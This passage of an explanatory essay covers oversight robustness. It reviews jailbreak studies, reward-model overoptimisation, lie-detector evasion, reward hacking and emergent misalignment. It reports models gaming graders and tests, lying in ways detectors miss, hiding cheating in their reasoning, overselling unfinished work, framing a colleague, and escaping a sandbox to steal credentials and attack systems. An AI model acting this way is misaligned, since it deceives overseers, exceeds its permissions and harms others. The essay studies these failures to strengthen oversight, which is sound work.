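The paper calls this loss of accuracy a "robustness tax". If the loss is unavoidable, the most capable systems at any given time are likely to be ones whose developers have not made them robust. This would be a problem for oversight, because a developer who picks the judge with the best average score may be picking one that is easy to exploit. Protecting a system against one kind of attack also seems to reduce its protection against another.

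The trade-off is not universal, however. In Go, good play and robust play are in principle the same, which is one reason Tseng and colleagues chose the game. The Go programs were still vulnerable, so the trade-off cannot be the only cause of fragility. The classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained against attacks usually did at least as well as before on ordinary inputs. In some cases, then, defending a model may require extra training but no loss of ordinary performance.

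One drawback of making chatbots harder to fool is that they refuse some harmless requests. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block harmful inputs and outputs. In automated tests, the filters reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. An early version refused many legitimate requests and needed about 20% more computation, though later versions largely fixed both problems. Even so, four people got past all eight levels of a public test after five days.

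### Commercial models and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar manipulation. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October of that year. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of malicious request, in every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they obtained were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

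But some systems had become much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new attack. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that this progress is not universal. Other recent models could still be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, and even the well-defended ones were often easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology.

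Greater capability is probably not the cause of the 40-fold increase. AISI used data from a public attack competition to compare models' scores on a standard capability test with how well they resisted attacks. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their safeguards. AI Frontiers reports that scores on a test of known jailbreaks rose from 37% for the original GPT-4 to 72–73% for OpenAI's later o1-mini and o3-mini. That improvement may also be due to OpenAI's safety work rather than greater capability, and resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

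More capable systems may sometimes be easier to attack. AISI gives the example of a chatbot monitored by a weaker model. An attacker can talk to the chatbot in a language or code that the monitor doesn't understand, and a less capable chatbot would not have understood it either.

### From refusing to grading

The example of the weak monitor applies directly to oversight, because a model that becomes more capable while its overseer stays the same can produce work that the overseer cannot follow. This suggests that developers should improve overseers at least as fast as the models they oversee. But the Go results show that greater capability is not enough to protect an overseer, since KataGo was far stronger than the adversary that beat it.

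Other findings about jailbreaks are harder to apply to overseers. If a safeguard makes a chatbot robust by making it more cautious, the chatbot annoys users by refusing doubtful requests, but developers can accept some of this in return for safety. The same safeguard would do much more harm in an overseer, which has to tell good work from bad. If the overseer gives low scores to everything unusual, the overseen model learns to avoid unusual work, including work that is unusually good. A chatbot can also recognise a request for help with a biological weapon without being able to answer it, whereas an overseer may have to judge a proof or a program that it could not have written.

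The attackers differ too. An expert who tried one input every minute for seven hours would make 420 attempts, while each of Lyu and colleagues' small training runs included 76,800 scored answers. The expert's attempts are much better aimed, so one cannot convert seven hours of expert work into an equivalent number of training steps. But an overseer that would take an expert all day to fool could still be fooled in training.

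Attacks that take more effort can still succeed, so how much it helps to make a model harder to fool depends on how much effort the attacker can put in. Many would-be criminals will give up if a jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work. In training, the potential attacker is the model being trained, and developers decide how long it trains. They have a reason to train it for a long time, because longer training usually produces a more useful model. A harder-to-fool overseer may be good enough if training stops before the model finds a way to exploit it, but developers would need some way of knowing when to stop.

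Letting an overseer use more compute on each answer may also help. Search made KataGo harder to beat, and Howe and colleagues cite work suggesting that extra compute at answer time makes language models more robust. Judging by the Go results, however, even a modest improvement could require a lot of compute.

Some attack results probably make overseers look worse than they are. Howe and colleagues added strings of text that a language model would rarely write, and a KL penalty would make a model in training even less likely to write them. The Go adversary started from random play and trained only to beat KataGo. An overseen model usually starts out competent at its task, and it may get a high score more easily through honest work than by fooling the overseer. Attack studies are therefore much better evidence that overseers rate some bad outputs highly than that ordinary training will find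 them.

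## What happens when a model is trained against a fallible overseer

To test whether ordinary training leads a model to find an overseer's mistakes, researchers train the model against an imperfect overseer and track both the overseer's score and the true quality of the outputs. True quality is harder to measure, because paying people to rate enough outputs at every stage of training would be very expensive.

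In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as true quality by definition. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, and then optimised a language model against them.

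They applied the pressure through best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the overseer picks the one it scores highest. Only reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence.

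### Quality rises, then falls

At first the true quality rose along with the overseer's score. Later it fell while the overseer's score went on rising. Two formulas fit the gain in true quality, R:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Here a reflects how much quality the initial optimisation adds, and b reflects how quickly that benefit declines. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

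Suppose that for best-of-n selection a = 1 and b = 0.2 (these values are invented). Suppose also that the overseer's score simply equals d, since Gao and colleagues found that it eventually grew roughly in a straight line. The KL divergence for best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can work out how many answers each value of d requires:

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Overseer's score | True quality |
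|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting level at d = 5. A developer who saw only the overseer's score would think the outputs had improved throughout.

Choosing among 200 billion answers is impractical, so best-of-n selection would never undo all the gains in this example. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. It also loses quality more slowly as d increases. The gains disappear at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak by the second formula, and at twice that distance by the first. A safe value of d for one method is therefore little guide to a safe value for the other.

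Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n selection after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random error in the overseer's scores can't by itself explain the fall in true quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing high scores selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality. True quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it wouldn't fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the outputs become unlike the overseer's training data. Among ordinary answers, for example, longer ones may usually be better. An overseer that has learned this will still give higher scores to longer answers when they are already far too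 long.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. If b in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the peak moves from d = 2.5 to d = 5, and the quality there doubles to 2.5. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times made no difference.

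Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not exploit its overseer noticeably sooner than a smaller one. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between the overseer's score and the true quality was also nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, but they tried only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate an overseer deliberately. They think the formulas may break down for models that can.

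Their results on the KL penalty were disappointing. The penalty slowed the model down, but quality at any given distance from the starting model was no better than without it, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. To stop in the right place, a developer has to know roughly where the peak is. (The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.)

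Training without a separate reward model does not seem to help either. Some methods train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

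σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. More optimisation can help while K is the smaller term. Once K exceeds the other term, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the overseer's errors.

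The logarithm makes progress slow. If p is 1%, then 100,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 7.6, and 10 million support about 12.2. So a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling on quality by only about 27%. The result assumes that all the comparisons were chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover training in which people keep rating new outputs.

Aouad and colleagues checked the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, overseers of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best quality that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and sometimes slightly better, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse. If the pattern holds for human raters and for reinforcement learning, neither of which they tested, developers can't expect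 to solve the problem by collecting more comparisons.

### Decline without much movement

A small experiment with a legal-reasoning model, in *Better Call Reward* (2026), suggests that a model isn't necessarily safe just because it stays close to where it started, although the curves above might give that impression. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at step 45 was still below 0.01. Researchers calculate KL divergence in different ways, so it would be wrong to place this result on Gao and colleagues' curve, but a limit of several units would clearly not have stopped the decline.

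On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and only four right that it had got wrong. Training also made its answers look more like a lawyer's work, with more citations, more legal jargon and an average of 86 more words.

How badly a model goes wrong also depends on what the reward leaves out. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about charts earned reward only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the original level, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. When the reward also depended on the content of the answers, each unit of reward came with more than four times as much accuracy.

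An optimiser can exploit a fallible overseer without changing the language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the agent's score from an AI judge. The judge gave weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The judge had a similar flaw. Its developers had adjusted it until it matched human labels 80% of the time on a small set of cases, but it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

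All these experiments used small models, narrow tasks or artificial measures of quality. They make it very plausible that training can find an overseer's errors, but they are much less useful for estimating how often this will happen in a large commercial training run.

### Training with a lie detector

FAR.AI's work on lie detectors more directly addresses how accurate an overseer must be. Researchers can often tell from a model's internal activations whether it is lying. Developers could therefore have a detector flag suspicious answers for expert review and leave the rest to cheaper raters. But the model might learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

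Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 examples to test this. Each contains some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's chief financial officer asks an app whether anything unusual has happened. The records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies any incident. The experiment had three stages:

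1. The researchers trained a detector on 5% of the examples, for which they supplied the correct labels.
2. They gave every undetected lie in the remaining examples a value of 2, every truthful answer 1 and every detected lie −1, and used these values to generate preferences. An undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time.
3. They trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters on the preferences.

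The values represent cheap raters who like convincing lies and experts who reject lies but see only flagged answers. An undetected lie still scores highest, so this scheme doesn't remove the incentive to deceive.

For the last stage, Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from a reward model's scores. With DPO, it learns only from the pairs of answers already in the dataset. In three of the runs, the trained models lied at these rates:

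| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of lies. Below that threshold, the models lied in over 85% of their answers, and nearly all those lies went undetected. With DPO, deception increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. A model trained with DPO gets no feedback on its own answers, so it has little chance to learn which lies get past the detector. The same limitation may explain why DPO usually produces less capable models.

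The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 68%, models trained with a weak penalty told undetected lies about 90% of the time, and strengthening the penalty brought deception down towards zero. At a detection rate of about 91%, the penalty made much less difference. This looks more encouraging than Gao and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible because the starting model here was mostly honest, so a penalty for moving away from it also discouraged learning to lie.

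### How accurate is accurate enough?

If a model lied at random, simple arithmetic suggests that the required detection rate would be well below 70–75%. When a detector catches a share t of lies, a random lie is worth an average of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. The truth is worth 1, and the average value of a random lie falls below that once the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 70%, it is −0.1. The GRPO models lied anyway because they had learned to produce the kinds of lies that the detector missed, and these were worth 2 every time.

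The average detection rate is therefore the wrong measure, unless it is so high that the remaining lies are too rare to learn from. Cundy and Gleave suspect that at 91% detection, the reward model didn't learn from the few lies that got through. When they used a more powerful reward model, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate. A better learner needs fewer examples to learn a flaw, so a detector that is accurate enough for one model may not be for its successor.

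*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment on models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and found better results with larger models, despite this reason to expect worse ones. The researchers adjusted the KL penalty so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. At low detection rates, the trend was much less certain.

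Larger reward models learned to favour undetected lies more strongly, at least when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer. But the larger language models were more honest before reinforcement learning began, which offset this effect. The improvement therefore came partly from a better starting model, and it might disappear in a longer training run that let the model move further from that starting point.

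Even in the best of these results, about one answer in seven was an undetected lie. The experiment's design may explain part of this. The simulated experts sometimes preferred a lie even after the detector had flagged it, so even a perfect detector would have left some lies among the preferred answers. Still, a rate of 14% might be tolerable in a low-stakes setting but not in a high-stakes one.

A developer can catch more lies by flagging more answers, but this causes more false alarms. These were rare when the detector and the language model had trained on the same kind of data, but much more common otherwise. A detector trained on a different dataset flagged over 30% of truthful answers from one family of models when set to catch 90% of lies. In another test, a detector trained on text from other AI systems flagged more than half of the truthful answers that a model with 8 billion parameters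 gave in its own style.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a cheaper version of the scheme without the experts, which gave every flagged answer a low value. Surprisingly, the models were about as honest as before, even when the detector wrongly flagged roughly half of the truthful answers. The study didn't measure whether the models became less useful, but they probably would if they learned to avoid truthful answers that the detector might flag.

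Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong KL penalty, a training method that gives the model little room to explore, and a separate monitor that plays no part in the labelling. The first three each partly make up for weakness in the others. But the KL penalty and the limit on exploration also restrict what the model can learn, so developers who want the most capable model will be reluctant to accept them.

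Lies were also easier to recognise in both studies than in real oversight, because every example offered a clear choice between a truthful answer and a lie, and the facts given were enough to identify the lie. Neither study included models that reason at length before answering, and the detector affected only the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite other experiments in which models learned to evade detectors when training penalised them directly for high detector scores, although a strong enough KL penalty prevented this in some of these experiments.

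### Rewarding the model for cheating

If a developer trains a model with some method of oversight and the model turns out well, the overseer may be reliable, or its mistakes may not have come up during training. In the second case, a different random seed or a longer run might have ended badly.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a more demanding test, which rewards the model for pleasing the overseer while displeasing a more reliable "reference" overseer. When the two agree, the reward is the same as in ordinary training. One formula with these properties is

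reward = r + λ(r − r*)

where r is the overseer's score, r* is the reference overseer's score, and λ sets how much the model gains from cheating. Take λ = 1, and suppose the overseer gives a good answer and a bad one 3 points each, while the reference overseer gives them 3 and 1. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer either answer, so a successful run may be a matter of luck. Under the test, the good answer still earns 3 but the bad one earns 5. If the model nevertheless performs well, its overseer probably leaves little room for cheating.

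The experiment used a simplified version of the word game CodeNames. A language model with 7 billion parameters gave a one-word clue, and a fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping at the first forbidden word. The true score was the number of good words it guessed. With an accurate overseer, the model averaged 3.29. The researchers then had a careless overseer ignore two of the four forbidden words:

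- In ordinary training, the model's true score was 2.78, although the overseer credited it with 4.22.
- With a strong incentive to cheat (λ = 0.75), the true score fell to 1.73, while the overseer's estimate was still 4.00.
- When a second model pointed out forbidden words that the overseer had missed, the true score was 2.95 in ordinary training and 2.87 with the same incentive.

In ordinary training, the careless overseer looks only slightly worse without the second model than with it (2.78 against 2.95), but with the incentive the difference is large. An incentive half as strong was enough to expose a milder flaw. When the overseer ignored one forbidden word, this weaker incentive reduced the true score by about 0.65 but the overseer's estimate by only about 0.05.

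How much developers learn from a pass depends on how thorough the search for exploits was. Under the same incentive, a simple program that picked the best of several randomly chosen clues pushed the true score down to 1.12, so the language model had missed much worse clues. A failure is ambiguous too, because a model might never find those exploits without the extra reward. The test also requires a reference overseer that developers can trust, so they can run it only on tasks that somebody can check and must assume that the results carry over to tasks that nobody can check.

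### Reward hacking in deployed models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in models used by the public. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. The company later traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. One reward signal in that training was meant to encourage a playful style, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

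The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, mentions increased by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks that later training data reinforced the habit because some of it included answers the models had written. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and developed the same habit.

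This is a mild case of exploitation, since a goblin is arguably playful and harmless. It matters here because the whole sequence happened at a leading developer. A learned habit earned too much reward, training spread it to situations where nobody had rewarded it, and people took months to find the cause although the symptom was obvious. A habit of hiding mistakes would have been much harder to notice.

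The goblin case doesn't show whether exploiting an overseer makes a model dangerous. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, including in situations its developers never considered. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. These versions had received no safety training and were not the released model.

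The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain programming style and that some other authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If a model follows its grader, the two copies should write different code. The difference between them grew during reinforcement learning, but it changed little in experiments that set two other authorities against each other. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Beliefs about what graders reward affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's.

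Højmark and colleagues distinguish this tendency from reward hacking, because a model can learn a particular trick without considering what its grader wants. But the two seem to be connected. Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. With the same method, the difference between the copies was 86 percentage points for that version, compared with 33 for the original model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood had trained in the same way changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that this model had taken up the hacking less strongly.

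## The objection that a vulnerable overseer only needs more human feedback

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to this argument in 2023. He accepted that a model in training will find its reward model's mistakes, but he denied that this makes ordinary training on human ratings unsafe, because people keep rating new outputs during training. He thought a fragile reward model does harm mainly by increasing the number of ratings developers need. Adam Gleave debated this with him at length and came to accept part of his objection.

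### How correction is supposed to work

Gleave set out the objection in four steps:

1. The reward model overrates some bad outputs, and training makes those outputs more common.
2. The bad outputs turn up among the ones people rate.
3. People give them low ratings, and developers retrain the reward model on these ratings.
4. The reward model stops overrating those outputs. It still overrates others, so the cycle repeats.

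Gleave understood Greenblatt to be arguing that enough rounds of ratings produce a robust reward model. Greenblatt corrected him, claiming only that the reward model will be mostly right about the current model's outputs. It needs to stay right only until the next batch of ratings arrives, and each batch lets developers optimise a little further.

In the earlier example, an overseer gives essays credit for long lists of references. The model in training starts to pad its lists, raters mark the padded essays down, and the reward model, retrained on their ratings, stops rewarding the padding. It might still give top marks to an essay written in Latin verse, but this does no harm if the model never writes one. Because developers release the trained model and not the reward model, any weaknesses that remain when training ends don't matter either.

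In this picture, poor robustness is a form of poor sample efficiency. If developers have to correct the reward model every 1,000 training steps instead of every 10,000, they need ten times as many batches of ratings. Greenblatt wasn't very worried about this because sample efficiency already seemed good enough and seemed to improve as models grew, and because companies have a strong commercial interest in improving it further. He thought there were other good reasons to work on robustness, but doubted that it was the best way to reduce the number of ratings needed.

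The loop does depend on people recognising bad outputs. Greenblatt said so himself, and he regards AI systems fooling people as quite a different problem from AI systems fooling each other.

### Four rounds of correction

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested the loop on small models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of people. This model had 7 billion parameters, the language model being trained had 410 million, and the reward models used to train it had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences between the latest language model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps.

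In the first round, true quality collapsed once the language model had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, this no longer happened, as long as each round of optimisation restarted from the original language model. Training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked best. But training it on only the newest ones also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more data than in the first round. So fresh ratings of the model's current outputs help even without increasing the amount of training data, as Greenblatt's argument requires.

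The improvement had mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every version of the experiment.

The results were much worse when each round continued from the language model produced by the previous round. The model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true quality did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because a model that has settled into one way of answering has few alternatives to learn from. Blending the over-optimised model with its starting point helped on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

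Correcting the reward model was therefore not enough to repair a model that had already exploited it. Developers can avoid this by returning to the original model each time, but they then lose whatever else the model had learned. The experiment was also favourable to Greenblatt in one respect, because the simulated raters' verdicts were correct by definition and nothing could fool them.

### Twenty corrections or a million

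Gleave agreed that enough repetition would probably work, but he was unsure how much would be enough, because the number of corrections needed might grow exponentially with the complexity of the flaw.

Suppose an overseer's flaw depends on 20 yes-or-no features of an answer, such as whether it contains a table or cites a source. If the overseer generalises by feature, one correction teaches it to stop overrating tables wherever they appear, and 20 corrections fix the flaw. If each combination of features needs its own correction, fixing the flaw takes 2^20, or 1,048,576, corrections.

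A team of 40 raters making one correction a minute would finish a million corrections in about 11 working weeks. The bigger problem is how quickly the number needed grows with the number of features. With 30 features, the overseer that generalises well needs 30 corrections, while the other needs over a billion, which would take the same team more than 200 years.

Greenblatt can reply that the model in training will never produce most of these combinations. If its answers differ from its usual starting combination in at most three of the 20 features, only 1,351 combinations are possible, and even an overseer that generalises badly can learn them all. A KL penalty has roughly this effect, and Gleave named it as the main reason training on human ratings might not need robust overseers. But developers want the model to improve, so they may have to let it move further, and if it can differ in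 up to ten features, 616,666 combinations are possible.

Real overseers probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. The Go programs that learned to handle one kind of ring and then lost to a similar one were close to the bad extreme. Gleave argued that adversarial training deliberately searches for a model's errors and still leaves it vulnerable, so he saw no reason why human ratings, which catch errors only as they happen to come up, should do better. This is a good reason to doubt that the loop produces robust reward models, but Greenblatt never said it would. His argument only requires the reward model to be accurate near the current model's outputs, and by that standard the results of Wolf and colleagues are fairly encouraging.

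The two also disagreed about what to infer from the success of RLHF. Greenblatt argued that if it needed too many ratings, developers would already be turning to cheaper and less safe training signals, such as automatic checks of outcomes. Gleave objected that the same reasoning would suggest there is little to worry about in AI safety at all, since InstructGPT behaved better than GPT-3, and GPT-4 better still. Greenblatt answered that one may extend a trend unless there is a specific reason to expect it to break. He saw such a reason for AI systems seizing power, but not for sample efficiency.

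Gleave suggested that human feedback has so far mostly picked out abilities that a model already had from imitating text. Taking a model well beyond human performance means teaching it new abilities, and he thought people could not supply ratings fast enough for the much longer training this requires. Greenblatt was unconvinced, because a model may need to be more capable than human writers to predict their writing well. If so, picking out existing abilities could be enough to go beyond human performance.

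Gleave also suspected that RLHF looks better than it is because people hear mainly about the tasks where it works, and that on other tasks, developers under commercial pressure would use a less reliable measure of success. This looks at least partly right in hindsight, since AI companies now train their models on many tasks that a program or another model grades, and models can often cheat those graders. But that is weak evidence that human ratings were too expensive, because running a program's tests is also a sensible way to check whether it works.

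### Removing the reward model

Gleave remarked that if the number of ratings needed did turn out to be exponential, developers might as well drop the reward model and train directly on people's feedback. Greenblatt pointed to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that had just appeared and seemed to do this. He thought it should completely resolve Gleave's worry about ordinary human feedback, though not about methods that use AI systems to help with oversight.

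The mathematics suggests otherwise. Training with a KL penalty aims for the highest average of the penalised reward, r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], where π and ρ are again the probabilities from the trained model and the starting model. The model that achieves the highest average satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + c(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. DPO uses this to avoid training a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model until the difference in β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] between two answers predicts which one people preferred. The language model then contains its own reward model, hence the subtitle of the paper that introduced DPO, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

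This implicit reward can be wrong in the same ways as an explicit one, and small errors can have large effects. In the usual model of preferences, a reward difference of one point means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If β is 0.1, fitting that preference exactly multiplies the model's odds of writing that answer rather than the other by e^10, or about 22,000. If raters chose the answer only because it was longer, the trained model will almost always write the longer one.

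Gleave guessed that DPO would make reward hacking implicit without removing it, and he suggested measuring this as Gao and colleagues had. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later confirmed his guess for DPO and two similar methods, in models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers lacked the computing power to test larger models, so the finding may not apply to the much larger models companies now train.

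DPO also poses a problem for Greenblatt's argument. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so people never see or correct what the model starts to write during training. Developers can collect new comparisons and train again, but they still need people to catch the errors. However, Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors suggested that a fixed set of comparisons gives the model less opportunity to learn what will go undetected.

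### Mistakes that people cannot see

In a later exchange, Gleave mostly conceded the point about ordinary human feedback. He agreed that the main issue is sample efficiency, and that the loop would probably work with enough ratings and some tuning. At worst, the model would keep moving from one exploit to the next without becoming useful, which he thought was probably not very dangerous.

He did not concede the case about scalable oversight. Greenblatt holds that the same reasoning covers debate and recursive oversight, where the person giving the corrective ratings has AI help. But the third step of the loop requires someone to notice that an output is bad, and scalable oversight is for work where people often can't. Suppose an AI judge accepts a long proof with a subtle error. If the person checking the judge also misses the error, the judge gets no correction, and approving the proof reinforces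 the judge's mistake.

Gleave himself suggested the solution he thought was best. Any method of scalable oversight has to handle people answering "I don't know" to many questions, so an overseer could learn to give the same answer when an input seems designed to fool it. The method would then treat that question like any other that people can't answer directly, for example by breaking it into parts. The overseer would only have to notice when it couldn't judge an input reliably, which Gleave thought was plausibly much easier than judging every input correctly, though far from solved. KataGo is a discouraging example because it stayed confident until shortly before it lost.

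Greenblatt's later account of working with AI systems also suggests that correction is weakest where checking is hard. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he writes, mainly from using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that leading models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. AI reviewers helped, but cheating models sometimes persuaded them, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. These are one person's impressions, and he notes that his tasks are unusually difficult and the problems are probably less common in everyday programming.

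He attributes most of this behaviour to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. That is consistent with his position in 2023, since he never claimed that ratings could correct mistakes that raters fail to see. But he has become more specific about what commercial incentives can do. He gives a probability of about 70% that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his own. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. He expects commercial incentives to help, perhaps a lot, without solving the problem. Much of the research needed to make advanced AI safe is hard to check, and he expects the market to help least with that kind of work.

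### Does cheating on a task lead to worse?

Gleave's remaining reply is that a mistake may have lasting effects even if it is later corrected. He pictures training as a path through many possible programs. If the model starts out harmless and training only rewards good behaviour, it may well stay harmless as it becomes more capable. But if training rewards bad behaviour for a while, it may strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers' interests. Later corrections might remove that part or teach it to hide better, and raters would see the bad outputs disappear in either case.

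Greenblatt thought exploiting a reward model was probably benign and would mainly make the product somewhat worse. He did not see why learning one trick after another should change how a model behaves elsewhere. He also said even fairly stupid models can exploit a reward model, so the problem should show up early, while the stakes are low and companies have a strong incentive to fix it. In their first discussion, Gleave said his central concern was the lasting effects of bad rewards. He later said he could see this going either way, and he would worry about exploitable overseers even if developers restarted the model after every correction.

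Researchers have since tested whether learning to cheat makes a model worse in other ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of AISI tried to reproduce an earlier Anthropic result with publicly available models. They trained four models on programming problems where the models could pass the tests without solving the problem. In one version, they described the ways of cheating and asked the models not to use them, but all four learned to cheat under most settings. In another version, the models had learned about the cheats from some 70,000 invented documents, and only two of the four went on to cheat.

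The researchers then looked for misconduct in six unrelated tests. The results were uneven:

- One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average. Most of this came from a single test, of whether it would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65%. On three of the other tests it was between 2.5% and 5.5%.
- The largest model showed little increase when the researchers had described the cheats in its instructions. In a version that combined the instructions with the documents, its rate of misconduct fell.
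- Two of the four models became worse after training on the documents alone, before they had cheated at all. So reading about cheating may account for some of the effect.

When Golechha and colleagues trained models with a KL penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but wrote in their reasoning that they were really solving the problem. Models trained without the penalty were more likely to reason openly about the cheat, and also misbehaved more elsewhere. The penalty may have limited the spread of bad behaviour while making the cheating harder for people to notice.

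A larger experiment in 2026 gave much more alarming results. Anthropic researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

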